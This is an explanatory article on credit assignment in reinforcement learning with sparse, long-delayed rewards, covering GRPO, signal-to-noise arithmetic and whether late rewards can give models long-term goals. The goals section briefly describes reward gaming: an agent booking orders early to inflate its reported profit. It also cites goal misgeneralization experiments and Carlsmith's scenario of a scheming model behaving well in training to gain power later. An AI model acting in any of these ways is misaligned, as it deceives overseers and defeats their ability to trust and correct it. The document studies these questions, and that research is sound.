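# Credit assignment over sparse, long-delayed rewards and its limits on goal formation

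## What is credit assignment, and what does it have to do with an AI's goals?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that came before a high score. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky posed the problem in 1961, noting that each success depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models, and the problem has grown as tasks have become longer. For a single mathematical answer, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the subject (Zhang, 2026), gives a range of 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. A task that involves tools and web pages can take 100 turns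 or more and up to a million tokens, and often the only score comes at the end.

Suppose an agent runs a small online shop for 90 days and makes 40 comparable decisions, such as which supplier to reorder from, whether to discount a slow-selling product, and how much to spend on an advertisement. Its only reward is the profit for the whole period, which it receives on day 90. Profit varies with a standard deviation of $5,000. Choosing the better option in any one decision raises expected profit by $50.

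Suppose profit is $3,000 above expectation. Some of the 40 decisions may have helped, but quite possibly none did. Even an agent that got all 40 right would earn only $2,000 more than one that got all 40 wrong (if the effects add up), and a good month for the whole market could easily add more than that. The agent's developers still have to turn that single profit figure into a change in the agent's behaviour.

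### Terms

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent is a program that takes actions in an environment. Its policy is the rule that gives a probability to each available action in each situation. In a language model, the network itself is the policy. The reward is the feedback signal. An episode is one complete run of the task, here the 90 days.

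The return at a given moment is the sum of all rewards from then until the end of the episode. Developers often discount it, multiplying each reward by a factor between 0 and 1 once for every step before it arrives. The factor matters a great deal over 90 days. At 0.99 per day, a dollar of final profit counts for about 41 cents on day 1. At 0.9 per day, the $50 at stake in an early decision counts for less than half a cent, so the agent learns almost nothing about its first weeks from the final profit. Without discounting, and with no reward before day 90, the return at every moment equals the final profit.

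An action can be correct without deserving credit. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the first move alone decides the outcome. Every later move is trivially optimal, because any alternative would have led to the same outcome, and so none deserves credit. Likewise, if a supplier contract signed on day 2 alone determined the shop's results for the quarter, nothing the agent did afterwards would deserve credit for them.

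### From one score to many decisions

The usual training rule for language models is some form of policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when the reward after them beat expectations, and less likely when it fell short. With a terminal reward (a single score at the end of the episode, with none before it) the rule is:

∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ is the model's adjustable parameters, J(θ) is the expected reward, R is the terminal reward, and b is the baseline, which is the reward the developers expected. The term π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The sum runs over all the actions in an episode, and E is an average over episodes, in practice the few that the developers have collected.

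For each of the shop's 40 decisions, the training program finds the parameter change that would make that decision more likely. It adds the 40 changes together and multiplies the total by one number, the shop's actual earnings minus its expected earnings. If the shop earned $23,000 against an expected $20,000, that number is 3,000 and every decision becomes more likely, including the foolish ones. If the shop earned $17,000, every decision becomes less likely.

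Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The average stays the same because the probabilities of the available actions always sum to one, so raising one lowers the others, and pushes of a constant size cancel out over many episodes. Without a baseline, a shop that always earns around $20,000 would strongly reinforce everything it did every quarter, and these large pushes would make it hard to detect the small differences in earnings that indicate which actions helped.

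The same cancellation keeps irrelevant decisions from building up credit. If the colour of the packaging has no effect on profit, good quarters add credit to whatever colour the agent used and bad quarters subtract it, and over enough quarters the two balance. For a decision worth $50, they do not quite balance, so a small net credit remains. An agent can therefore, in principle, learn 40 separate decisions from one score per episode, though the number of episodes it needs depends on the noise.

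Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an established method, gets its baseline from a second network, called a value function or critic, which predicts future reward from the present situation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), dropped the critic because it is typically about as large as the model itself and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. It subtracts that average from each attempt's score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the final value to every token in the attempt.

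If four copies of the shop agent finish with profits of $18,000, $23,000, $20,000 and $19,000, the average is $20,000. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each of the first copy's decisions receives −2,000, each of the second's +3,000, each of the third's 0 and each of the fourth's −1,000. GRPO compares only whole attempts, so every decision within an attempt gets the same credit.

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derived the method from the policy gradient and proved that, with a terminal reward and no discounting, a decisive reasoning step and filler in the same attempt get the same credit. They call this a credit assignment failure. That seems right for any single update but too strong for training as a whole, since averaging over many attempts still separates useful tokens from idle ones.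 Zhang similarly judges that uniform credit works tolerably for a single chain of reasoning but much less well for long tasks with tools, where one wrong call at turn 3 gives dozens of later correct actions the same penalty.

The method is crude but still in use. In October 2026, *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* still used GRPO with outcome-only rewards as the baseline to beat. Its refinement of the method beat that baseline by an average of 6.0 percentage points across five mathematics benchmarks, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

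GRPO suits mathematics better than running a shop, though. *DeepSeekMath* drew on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each question it used. A real shop cannot repeat the same quarter 64 times. Developers could open 64 shops at once, but each would have different customers and different luck.

The scores also differ. Mathematical answers are usually right or wrong, and Mishra and colleagues point out that a group of attempts produces no update if all of them succeed or all fail. Shops' profits almost never tie, so a group of shops almost always produces an update. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so that update is just as large when profits differ only because of luck as when they differ only because of skill.

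### Step delay, outside noise and calendar delay

The shop example contains three obstacles that people often treat as a single problem of late reward. We can distinguish them by changing one feature of the example at a time.

Suppose first that the shop is a simulation that involves no luck and runs through all 90 days in a second. The remaining problem is step delay, the number of decisions between an action and the reward it affects. The agent makes 39 more decisions after its first, and any of them might explain the result.

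Suppose instead that the agent makes a single decision and sees the profit a minute later, but the profit still varies by $5,000 for reasons unrelated to the agent. Even with almost no delay, the developers still have to detect a $50 effect in a figure that varies by 100 times that amount.

Finally, a decision might involve no luck but take 90 days to produce a result. Running two shops side by side, one with each option, would show which is better, but only after the 90 days. This wait is calendar delay, the real time between an action and the reward it affects. If the developers keep updating the model while they wait, the result will reflect the behaviour of an older version.

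In the shop example, the biggest obstacle seems to be variation that the agent doesn't control. If the agent tossed a coin for each of its 40 decisions, the standard deviation in profit from those choices would be about $158, because each choice moves profit $25 above or below the middle, and the square root of 40 times 25 is 158. Almost all of the $5,000 variation in profit therefore comes from customers, competitors and carriers. Cutting the agent's decisions from 40 to one would hardly make profit more informative about the remaining decision.

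Mathematical reasoning is very different. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained with GRPO, uses about 23,000 tokens on average for problems from AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students. That is a very long step delay when counted in tokens, but a program can check the answer as soon as it appears, and the correct answer does not depend on chance. The success of this kind of training is good evidence that a model can learn across a very long step delay, but much weaker evidence that it can learn from outcomes that are noisy or take months.

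Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two forms of step delay. In one, the early action pays off only if the right actions follow, as when an agent must pick up a key and later use it to open a door. In the other, the early action has already determined the outcome, and the agent has to disregard everything between that action and the reward. Many methods use closeness in time as a rough guide to credit. In a case like the supplier contract, this gives the email the agent sent on day 89 the credit that belongs to signing the contract on day 2.

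Sparse reward is different from delayed reward, though Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses them. A reward is delayed if it arrives long after the action that affects it, and is usually called sparse if it is zero almost everywhere. If a shop reported each day's profit to the agent 90 days late, the rewards would be delayed but not sparse. If it rewarded the agent immediately, but only for landing a rare wholesale customer, the rewards would be sparse but not delayed.

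The survey also describes a more demanding measure, information sparsity, which is based on how much knowing the agent's action changes the probabilities of the possible returns. By that measure the shop's reward is very sparse even though it is never zero, because a single decision barely changes the range of likely profits.

### Goals, habits, skills and reward

Training shapes a model's actions, but whether it also gives the model a goal is a separate question. Here, a goal is an outcome that a model represents and chooses its actions to bring about, across varied situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes a similar definition, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Pignatelli and colleagues instead use "goal" to mean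 a ranking of possible histories that a reward function can express. In their sense, the shop has a goal as soon as someone decides to reward profit, regardless of what the agent learns.

The contrast between goals and habits comes from experimental psychology. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call behaviour goal-directed when it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. Past reinforcement forms a habit, which then runs regardless of what its outcome is now worth.

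Two tests distinguish goal-directed behavior from habit. In the devaluation test, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpalatable, and then see whether the rat keeps pressing, without delivering any food. A rat that was pressing to get the food slows down, while a rat pressing out of habit continues. In the contingency test, experimenters begin delivering the food whether or not the rat presses, and again only the goal-directed rat presses less.

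The second test also applies to the shop. Suppose the agent has offered a discount every Friday through many profitable quarters, and then it can see from its sales data that customers have begun to buy just as much on Fridays without one. An agent that pursues profit will drop the discount, while an agent with a discounting habit will keep it.

However, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters who fail to devalue the outcome properly will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Likewise, the shop agent may have profit as its goal but have failed to detect the change in the data. Dolan and Dayan also report that animals' behaviour tends to start out goal-directed and become habitual with long training. It is unclear how far this applies to neural networks, but it is a reason not to assume that more reinforcement means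 a stronger goal.

A skill can serve many goals. Forecasting demand is useful both to an agent that pursues profit and to one that pursues market share at a loss. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an experiment in which an agent's skill carried over to a new setting, along with a goal its designers had not intended. The agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers then provided more keys than boxes, the agent still competently collected keys it had no use for.

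Unlike all of these, the reward is a number that a training program computes and uses to update the model, which may or may not come to care about it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes the thing that training rewards (gold coins, in his example) from the process that counts the coins and assigns the score. An agent rewarded for the shop's profit might pursue profit, something that usually goes with profit, such as sales, or the figure in the day-90 report. If it pursued the figure in the report, it would have a reason to book next quarter's orders early.

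A developer cannot tell from good performance in training which of these they have. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a maze whose start and finish never move during training. A policy that has memorised the route, one that heads for the place where the finish has always been, and one that looks for the finish wherever it is will all score perfectly. The differences show only when the maze changes. If the finish moves, only the third policy still reaches it. If the start moves, the first policy's memorised route no longer works, but the second policy still reaches the usual spot.

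*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the inside of a network of this kind, which had been trained in mazes where the target, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner. In some new mazes, the network went to the corner instead of the cheese. The paper identified several channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location. It concluded that the network pursued different goals depending on context and represented each goal redundantly in different places. A trained model may therefore have several goals at once.

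*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines goals through behaviour alone, without requiring an internal representation. This definition is easier to apply, but it seems inadequate for working out what goals late rewards can instil. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*: an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, and an agent with a different goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it. They add that no established method yet exists for attributing goals to such systems.

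Their own study had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate a grid to a marked square. They could decode some of the model's planned moves and a coarse map, including the target's approximate location, from its internal activity. When they placed a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The decoding suggests that the model uses this information, but a network can contain information without acting on it. Altering the representation and seeing the behaviour change to match would be stronger evidence.

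For the day-90 reward to shape a goal, training would have to change how the agent chooses actions. Before training, the agent's expectations about final profit have little influence on what it does. After training, something inside the model would represent final profit, and the agent would choose actions by their expected effect on that profit, even in situations training never covered, such as a new product line or a Friday on which discounts no longer work. The policy-gradient formula has no term for goals, so it can strengthen a goal only indirectly, by strengthening whatever in the network made the rewarded actions more likely, which might equally be a set of good habits.

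### The two questions

The first question is whether rewards that arrive this late can shape a model's goals at all, or whether noise and uniform credit leave them too weak. The second, practical question is whether training on outcomes that take months to arrive is infeasible or just slow and expensive. Answering one does not settle the other. Developers might be able to afford such training and find that it makes the model better at running a shop without giving it any lasting concern for profit. Or late rewards might be able to instil long-term goals, but only after more quarters than anyone would wait for.

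Credit assignment bears on a dispute about whether AI systems will develop long-term aims of their own. Carlsmith worries that a model with a beyond-episode goal, one about outcomes too late to affect its training reward, could behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that developers would probably run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". He said this would naturally produce a model that seeks reward on that timescale, though he thinks longer-term goals remain plausible. If late rewards cannot shape goals, or if collecting enough of them takes too long, then training directly on distant outcomes is an unlikely source of long-term aims, and anyone who expects such aims has to argue from how models generalise from shorter tasks. If the difficulty is only time and money,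 a company that wants an agent to run a business for years has an obvious reason to pay for the training.

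## How much does the learning signal weaken when the reward comes late?

The signal about a decision is the difference it makes to the final reward, and the noise is everything else that makes the reward vary. If the difference is d and the reward's standard deviation is s, the signal-to-noise ratio is d²/s². If a decision in the shop changes profit by $50, and profit has a standard deviation of $5,000, the ratio is 1/10,000. This ratio determines how many 90-day runs the developers need to tell the better option from the worse one.

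### The noise around one decision

Suppose the developers run n shops, and in each one the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to discount a slow-selling product. About half the shops get each option. If one shop's profit has a standard deviation of s, the average profit of n/2 shops has a variance of 2s²/n. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 4s²/n, so its standard error is 2s/√n.

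A common standard in statistics is 80% power at the 5% level. A test that meets it detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect where there is none 5% of the time. This requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%). Setting d = 2.8 × 2s/√n and solving for n gives:

n ≈ 31.4 × s²/d²

In the shop, s is 100 times d, so the developers need about 314,000 shops, each running for 90 days. A decision worth $100 would need a quarter as many, and one worth $25 would need four times as many.

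The policy gradient is the same comparison in another form. Let p be the probability that the agent picks the better option, and let one parameter set the log-odds of that choice. The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p when the agent picks the better option and −p when it picks the worse one. Multiplying by profit minus the baseline gives an update with a mean of p(1 − p)d and a variance of about p(1 − p)s². When p = 1/2, the squared mean is d²/(4s²) times the variance, or 1 part in 40,000 for one shop. Averaging over n shops multiplies that ratio by n, so the average update reaches 2.8 standard errors at the same 314,000 shops.

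The number of decisions between the discount and the final profit matters in this formula only if it changes d or s. The developers can test all 40 decisions on the same 314,000 shops if the agent tosses an independent coin for each decision, although at 80% power they should expect to miss the effects of about eight.

The developers would need fewer shops if they used a baseline that predicts each shop's profit, from local demand for example, because subtracting the prediction removes the variation it explains. If it explains 90% of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is about $1,580 and the developers need about 31,400 shops. Subtracting the average profit from every shop's profit leaves s unchanged, because s already measures variation around the average.

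The prediction can use information from after the decision, such as industry-wide sales for the quarter. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), such hidden information does not bias the update if, given the situation, it is independent of the agent's action. Industry-wide sales would qualify because one small shop's discount hardly affects them, but the shop's own sales in the following week would not.

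A late reward can also add noise directly. If profits on different days vary independently, the variance of a 90-day total is 90 times that of a single day, so one day's profit has a standard deviation of about $527. If the whole $50 benefit of a discount arrives on the day the agent offers it, developers who score the decision on that day's profit need only about 3,500 shops. Scoring it on the 90-day total requires 90 times as many, because the total includes unrelated variation from the other 89 days. But when the $50 benefit of a supplier contract builds up over the whole quarter, no single day's profit captures the benefit, so developers have to accept the noise in the total.

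### A measured case: advertising

Large companies face noise more than 100 times the size of the effect when they advertise. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments with large US retailers and financial firms, which together cost $2.8 million. The median campaign ran for 14 days and reached more than a million people.

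A representative campaign built from the retailers' median figures costs 14 cents per customer and has to raise sales by 35 cents per customer to earn a 25% return. Sales average $7 per customer over the period, with a standard deviation of $75. Even this very profitable campaign would explain only about five millionths of the variation in sales.

The noise here is 214 times the effect, so the formula above gives a sample size of about 1.4 million customers. Lewis and Rao's calculations, which use a slightly looser test, agree well. An experiment would detect the effect about 95% of the time with 2 million customers, but only 26% of the time with 200,000.

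Those numbers are for detecting whether the advertisements had any effect, and it is much harder to tell whether they were worth the money. The median standard error on the return was 26.1 percentage points, which makes the confidence interval about 100 points wide. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. To detect a 10% return, the median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many customers, and the median experiment at a financial firm 1,241 times as many. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), concludes that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks.

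This is good evidence that noise alone can prevent credit assignment. Each experiment tested essentially one decision, usually within weeks, with a random control group and sales records for individual customers. A long-running agent would usually have less information. However, the results may not apply to small firms or new products, where advertising could have a larger effect relative to the noise. The experiments also became more precise as firms spent more per customer, because a bigger campaign has to produce a bigger effect to earn the same return.

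The firms would have done even worse without a control group. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement aimed at people who were already 10% more likely to buy. The difference in purchases between people who saw it and people who did not would be about 600 times the effect of the advertisement. An agent that learned from old sales records would have the same problem if it had mostly offered discounts in slow weeks. Policy gradient methods avoid this by relying on random variation in the agent's own choices, which works only while the agent keeps varying them.

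Lewis and Rao also report that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising. They attribute this to weak selective pressure, since firms with such poor feedback rarely find out that they are spending the wrong amount. By analogy, a model trained on rewards this noisy might keep many of its initial habits, though developers can pool results from many copies of a model, whereas rival firms cannot pool theirs.

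### What additional decisions contribute

The calculation for one decision treated the shop's other 39 decisions as part of the noise, although they add little to it. Without outside luck, T independent coin-toss decisions would give profit a variance of Td²/4. Putting this into the formula gives about 7.84T episodes, which is roughly 784 for T = 100 and a little over 300 for the shop's 40 decisions.

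With both sources of noise, and with σ as the standard deviation due to outside luck, the need is:

n ≈ 31.4 × σ²/d² + 7.84 × (T − 1)

For the shop, outside luck accounts for about 314,000 episodes and the other decisions for about 300. Adding 100 more decisions worth $50 each would raise the total by 0.25%.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, found the same straight-line pattern. Their agent labelled handwritten digits and received a reward immediately after each label. They made credit assignment harder by having the algorithm also credit each reward to earlier labels, over horizons from 1 to 256 steps. They derived that the variance of the gradient has one part set by the task and another that grows almost linearly with the horizon. The number of labels the agent needed to reach 99% accuracy rose with the horizon in close to a straight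 line, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large models.

That test isolates the arithmetic well, but it is an easy case for learning because each digit was unrelated to the one before and the agent never had to explore to find a reward. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the task-dependent part is ever negligible in realistic tasks.

Wei and colleagues measured the noise scale, which is the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of its average. They used two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run, and gave the agent its reward only at the end of each episode. Lengthening the episode 40-fold, from 5 steps to 200, raised the noise scale about 41-fold for the pendulum (from 13 to 533) and about 28-fold for the robot (from 144 to 4,032).

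Wei and colleagues also proved that the noise scale grows at most linearly with the number of steps if the total reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the episode is, the average squared gradient of each action's log-probability stays below a fixed limit, and the true gradient does not shrink as episodes lengthen. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derived similar linear growth for rewards given at the end of an episode, and pointed out that methods that randomly perturb the model's parameters instead of its actions avoid this source of noise.

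Zhang claims in a survey that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single turn, because the variance of the whole gradient grows in proportion to the number of turns. But the whole gradient adds up the noise from all 100 actions, so its variance doesn't imply that each action's own update is 100 times noisier. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward cannot exceed 0.25, regardless of the number of turns. If choosing the right tool raises the pass rate from 45% to 55%, detecting that difference takes about 785 attempts whether the task has 5 turns or 100.

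The 100-fold figure is right in some cases, though. A language model uses the same network for every turn, so if only one turn in 100 matters, the other 99 can add noise to the same parameters but no signal. The figure is also about right when the agent's other decisions are the only source of variation, as in the shop without luck.

It can also be too optimistic. Pignatelli and colleagues expect each action to affect a vanishingly small share of the outcome as tasks become more complex. Suppose the $2,000 at stake in the shop's 40 decisions were spread over 4,000 decisions worth 50 cents each, with the same outside luck. Testing one decision would then take more than 3 billion shops rather than 314,000, which is 10,000 times as many. So having 100 times as many decisions can leave the number of shops needed almost unchanged, or multiply it by 100 or by 10,000, depending on what happens to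 d and s.

### Learning without identifying the good decisions

It takes 314,000 shops to be confident about a particular decision, but an agent can improve with far fewer. Suppose the developers run some number of shops with coin-toss decisions, then have the agent adopt whichever option did better on average in each of the 40 cases, however small the difference. The table shows the expected result compared with an agent that keeps tossing coins.

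| Shops run | Chance of adopting the better option | Expected correct decisions out of 40 | Expected gain per shop per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% | 22.5 | $126 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 27.7 | $383 |
| 31,400 | 81% | 32.5 | $624 |
| 100,000 | 94% | 37.7 | $886 |
| 314,000 | 99.7% | 39.9 | $995 |

The most the agent could gain is $1,000. With 10,000 shops, it gets more than a third of that, even though a statistical test would fail to confirm most of the 40 decisions. Small biases in the right direction add up across decisions, while the errors partly cancel. (A single tendency that shifted many of the decisions together would have a larger combined effect, and so would be easier to detect.)

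Gradient descent exploits the same fact in many small steps. Wei and colleagues give a formula for how closely an average over B episodes matches the direction of the true gradient:

expected cosine ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B)

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. Here ν is the noise scale, and c is the best match the method could reach with unlimited data, which is 1 for an unbiased method. In the robot task, the formula's median error against the measured values was 0.003.

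For the shop, ν is about 40,000 however many decisions there are, because each additional $50 decision adds signal and noise in the same proportion. With a batch of 1,000 shops, the cosine is about 0.16, so the update goes mostly sideways and slightly uphill. With 40,000 shops, it is about 0.71.

The sideways movement forces the developers to take smaller steps, because a large step in a nearly random direction could undo what the model already does well. If we approximate the reward as a smooth hill with the same curvature in every direction, the best step size and the expected gain from each update both fall by a factor of 1 + ν/B, which is 41 for batches of 1,000 shops. Noise therefore makes learning slower and more expensive, but the agent still learns something on average with any number of shops.

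The signal also fades as the agent learns. The signal-to-noise ratio of one update is p(1 − p)d²/s², which is highest when the agent is undecided. Once the agent picks the better option 95% of the time, it rarely tries the alternative, and confirming the $50 difference from its own behaviour would take about 1.65 million shops. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in control problems where the ratio could be calculated exactly. Noise typically rose relative to signal as the policy approached an optimum. In some cases the noise-to-signal ratio grew without limit, which can make training unstable or cause the policy to collapse. A noisy late reward might therefore give a model a preference for the better option without ever making it choose that option reliably.

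### When only complete success earns a reward

In the shop, a good decision is worth $50 regardless of the agent's other 39 decisions. In many other tasks, a decision's value depends on the rest. A long calculation, for example, may be worthless if any step is wrong, so the learning signal depends on how often the model gets every step right.

*h1* (2025) derived that, for a chain of steps where success in the remaining steps is unlikely, the signal-to-noise ratio for improving any one step is roughly proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the pass rate for the whole chain. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a chain of 100 independent steps in about 0.6% of attempts, compared with 37% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. Small differences in per-step accuracy therefore make a large difference to how much a model can learn from long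 tasks.

The extreme case is the combination lock problem, in which an agent makes a series of two-way choices and receives a reward only if every one is right. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the problem back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons, and explains why simple methods fail on it. An agent that starts by estimating every action's value at zero receives only zeros until its first complete success, so its estimates don't change before then. In the version in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), such an agent keeps choosing each action with probability one half. It would need about 1.1 trillion attempts on average to open a lock with 40 choices, even though each choice always has the same result.

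One remedy might be to start some attempts partway through. The agent could practise the last choice until it got it right, then the last two, and so on. In an ordinary lock, this would take only about 80 attempts. However, Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, proved that restarts do not always help. The proof uses a lock that gives a reward only at the end and lets the agent start from a broad mixture of situations at any stage. The situations almost never look the same twice, so the agent cannot recognise where it is. Restarts from the second half of the lock yield the same mixture of rewards whatever the agent does, and restarts from the first half give useful information only if the agent already has the whole remaining sequence right.

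Li shows that any deterministic algorithm that must choose its answer from the given set of policies needs a number of attempts exponential in the length of such a lock. If the restarts also land often enough in every situation that any single action could lead to, the exponent falls from the length to roughly its square root. These are worst cases, which Li built to defeat every shortcut.

Developers of language models rarely start from blind guessing. A model that already gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time will succeed about once in 170 attempts, compared with about once in 10³⁰ for a model that guesses between two options at each step. The lower bounds for blind exploration are therefore a serious obstacle only for behaviour that the model almost never produces by itself, such as, perhaps, a multi-year strategy that no model has tried.

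### When a longer task costs almost nothing extra

Other theoretical results are much more encouraging. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, compared long tasks with contextual bandits, problems in which the agent makes a single choice and sees the result. With S possible situations and A actions, they proved that an agent can come within ε of the best achievable reward in a number of episodes that grows roughly as:

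SA/ε² + S²A/ε

The length of the task enters only through logarithms, so a task 100 times as long needs only slightly more episodes.

Their proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and that the agent can see which one it is in. It also assumes that rewards are never negative and total at most 1 per episode. The chance that an action leads from one situation to another must stay the same throughout the episode. Zhang and colleagues note that if this chance changes from step to step, the dependence on length returns. The agent has to explore deliberately, by recording what it has tried and adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions it knows little about.

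This does not contradict the result for blind guessing, because the agent explores deliberately. An agent that can see its position in a combination lock can make progress before any reward arrives. It can notice that one choice led to a new position and the other to a dead end, return to the new position, and continue from there. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes another method based on this idea. It picks one policy for each combination of step, situation and action, designed to reach that combination often without giving up too much reward. The number of policies is the number of steps times the number of situations times the number of actions, whereas considering every possible policy separately would require a number of episodes exponential in the number of situations and the length of the task.

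These assumptions fit a real business poorly. The shop's 40 different decisions already make at least 40 situations, and adding the state of the market, the stock and the competition makes the number enormous. Zhang and colleagues also let the agent see the reward for each step, whereas the shop's agent sees only the total.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that see only the total reward for an episode. The number of episodes their method needs grows with the cube of the task's length, provided that the agent's models can represent the true rewards and values accurately and that no policy strays too far from a common set of situations. They also showed that even a very short task can be hard to learn from a single final score. In a two-step task they constructed, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number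 of features that determine the reward. With a separate reward for each step, it grows only with the square of the number of features.

Noise still increases the amount of data needed even when length does not, because the bound of Zhang and colleagues still contains 1/ε². If the shop's profits ranged from $0 to $40,000 and the developers rescaled them to between 0 and 1, a $50 difference would become 0.00125. Using that as ε, 1/ε² would be 640,000, before multiplying by the number of situations and actions.

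## How much can a model learn from a small number of rewards?

We can also describe a weak reward by counting the bits of information in it. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A terminal reward that only separates success from failure contains at most one bit, even if the episode lasted 90 days.

### Bits per reward

How close such a reward comes to one bit depends on the pass rate, p, the share of attempts that succeed. The average information per attempt is the entropy of the result:

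H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits per pass-or-fail reward | Attempts per bit | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.0114 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 5,500 | 16.6 |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, a success provides about 10 bits of information because it is rare, while a failure provides about 0.0014 bits because it is expected. The average is only 0.0114 bits per attempt. The formula is symmetric, so a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time gets the same average, which is a problem for developers who want to make a competent model more reliable.

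The last column comes from a comparison by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts each token of a huge collection of text and is then shown the correct one. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, it can gain up to −log₂ p bits, so it learns most when p is low. Patel's example is a model that gives "blue" a probability of 0.001% as the next word after "The sky is". In pretraining, the model is shown "blue" and can immediately make that word more likely. With reinforcement learning, it would have to guess a word, be told that the guess was wrong, and keep guessing from a vocabulary of around 100,000.

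Reinforcement learning provides more bits than seeing the answer when the pass rate is above one half. Patel considers this misleading, because scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of compute. A model that starts at 1 in 100,000 needs four such improvements to reach 1 in 10, and its attempts provide very little information for most of that time.

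The updates are also erratic at low pass rates, because most batches contain no success and the occasional batch with one produces a very large update. If GRPO sampled 64 attempts per question at a pass rate of 0.001, about 94% of the groups would contain no success and produce no update.

Patel's argument is strong for a model that has to learn a task from nothing, but much weaker for one that already completes the task sometimes. Patel himself describes pretraining as a way to raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins. He also thinks the pass rate explains why self-play succeeds, since a program that plays an opponent of similar strength wins about half the time.

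The limit also applies to rewards with more than two possible values. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a post by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, derives a general version for policy gradients. The update from one episode is a direction multiplied by a single number, the reward minus the baseline. The direction depends only on what the model did, so the developers could compute it before they saw the reward. All information about which behaviour the reward favours must therefore come from the single number. If that number can take B distinguishable values, the update contains at most log₂ B bits of this information, even if it changes billions of parameters. For example, a score with 32 levels provides at most 5 bits.

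An agent that also learned to predict its observations could learn much more from each episode. The shop agent sees thousands of customer responses in a quarter, and the limit on what it can learn from profit doesn't apply to what it can learn from them. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who has already founded one company and gained very little of her experience from the single bit of whether it succeeded.

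### Bits per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compared pretraining with reinforcement learning by how many bits of information a model can learn from each token. He estimated at most about 16 bits per token for pretraining, the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of up to 100,000. Later in pretraining, when the model can already predict most of the text, his estimate was about 3 bits.

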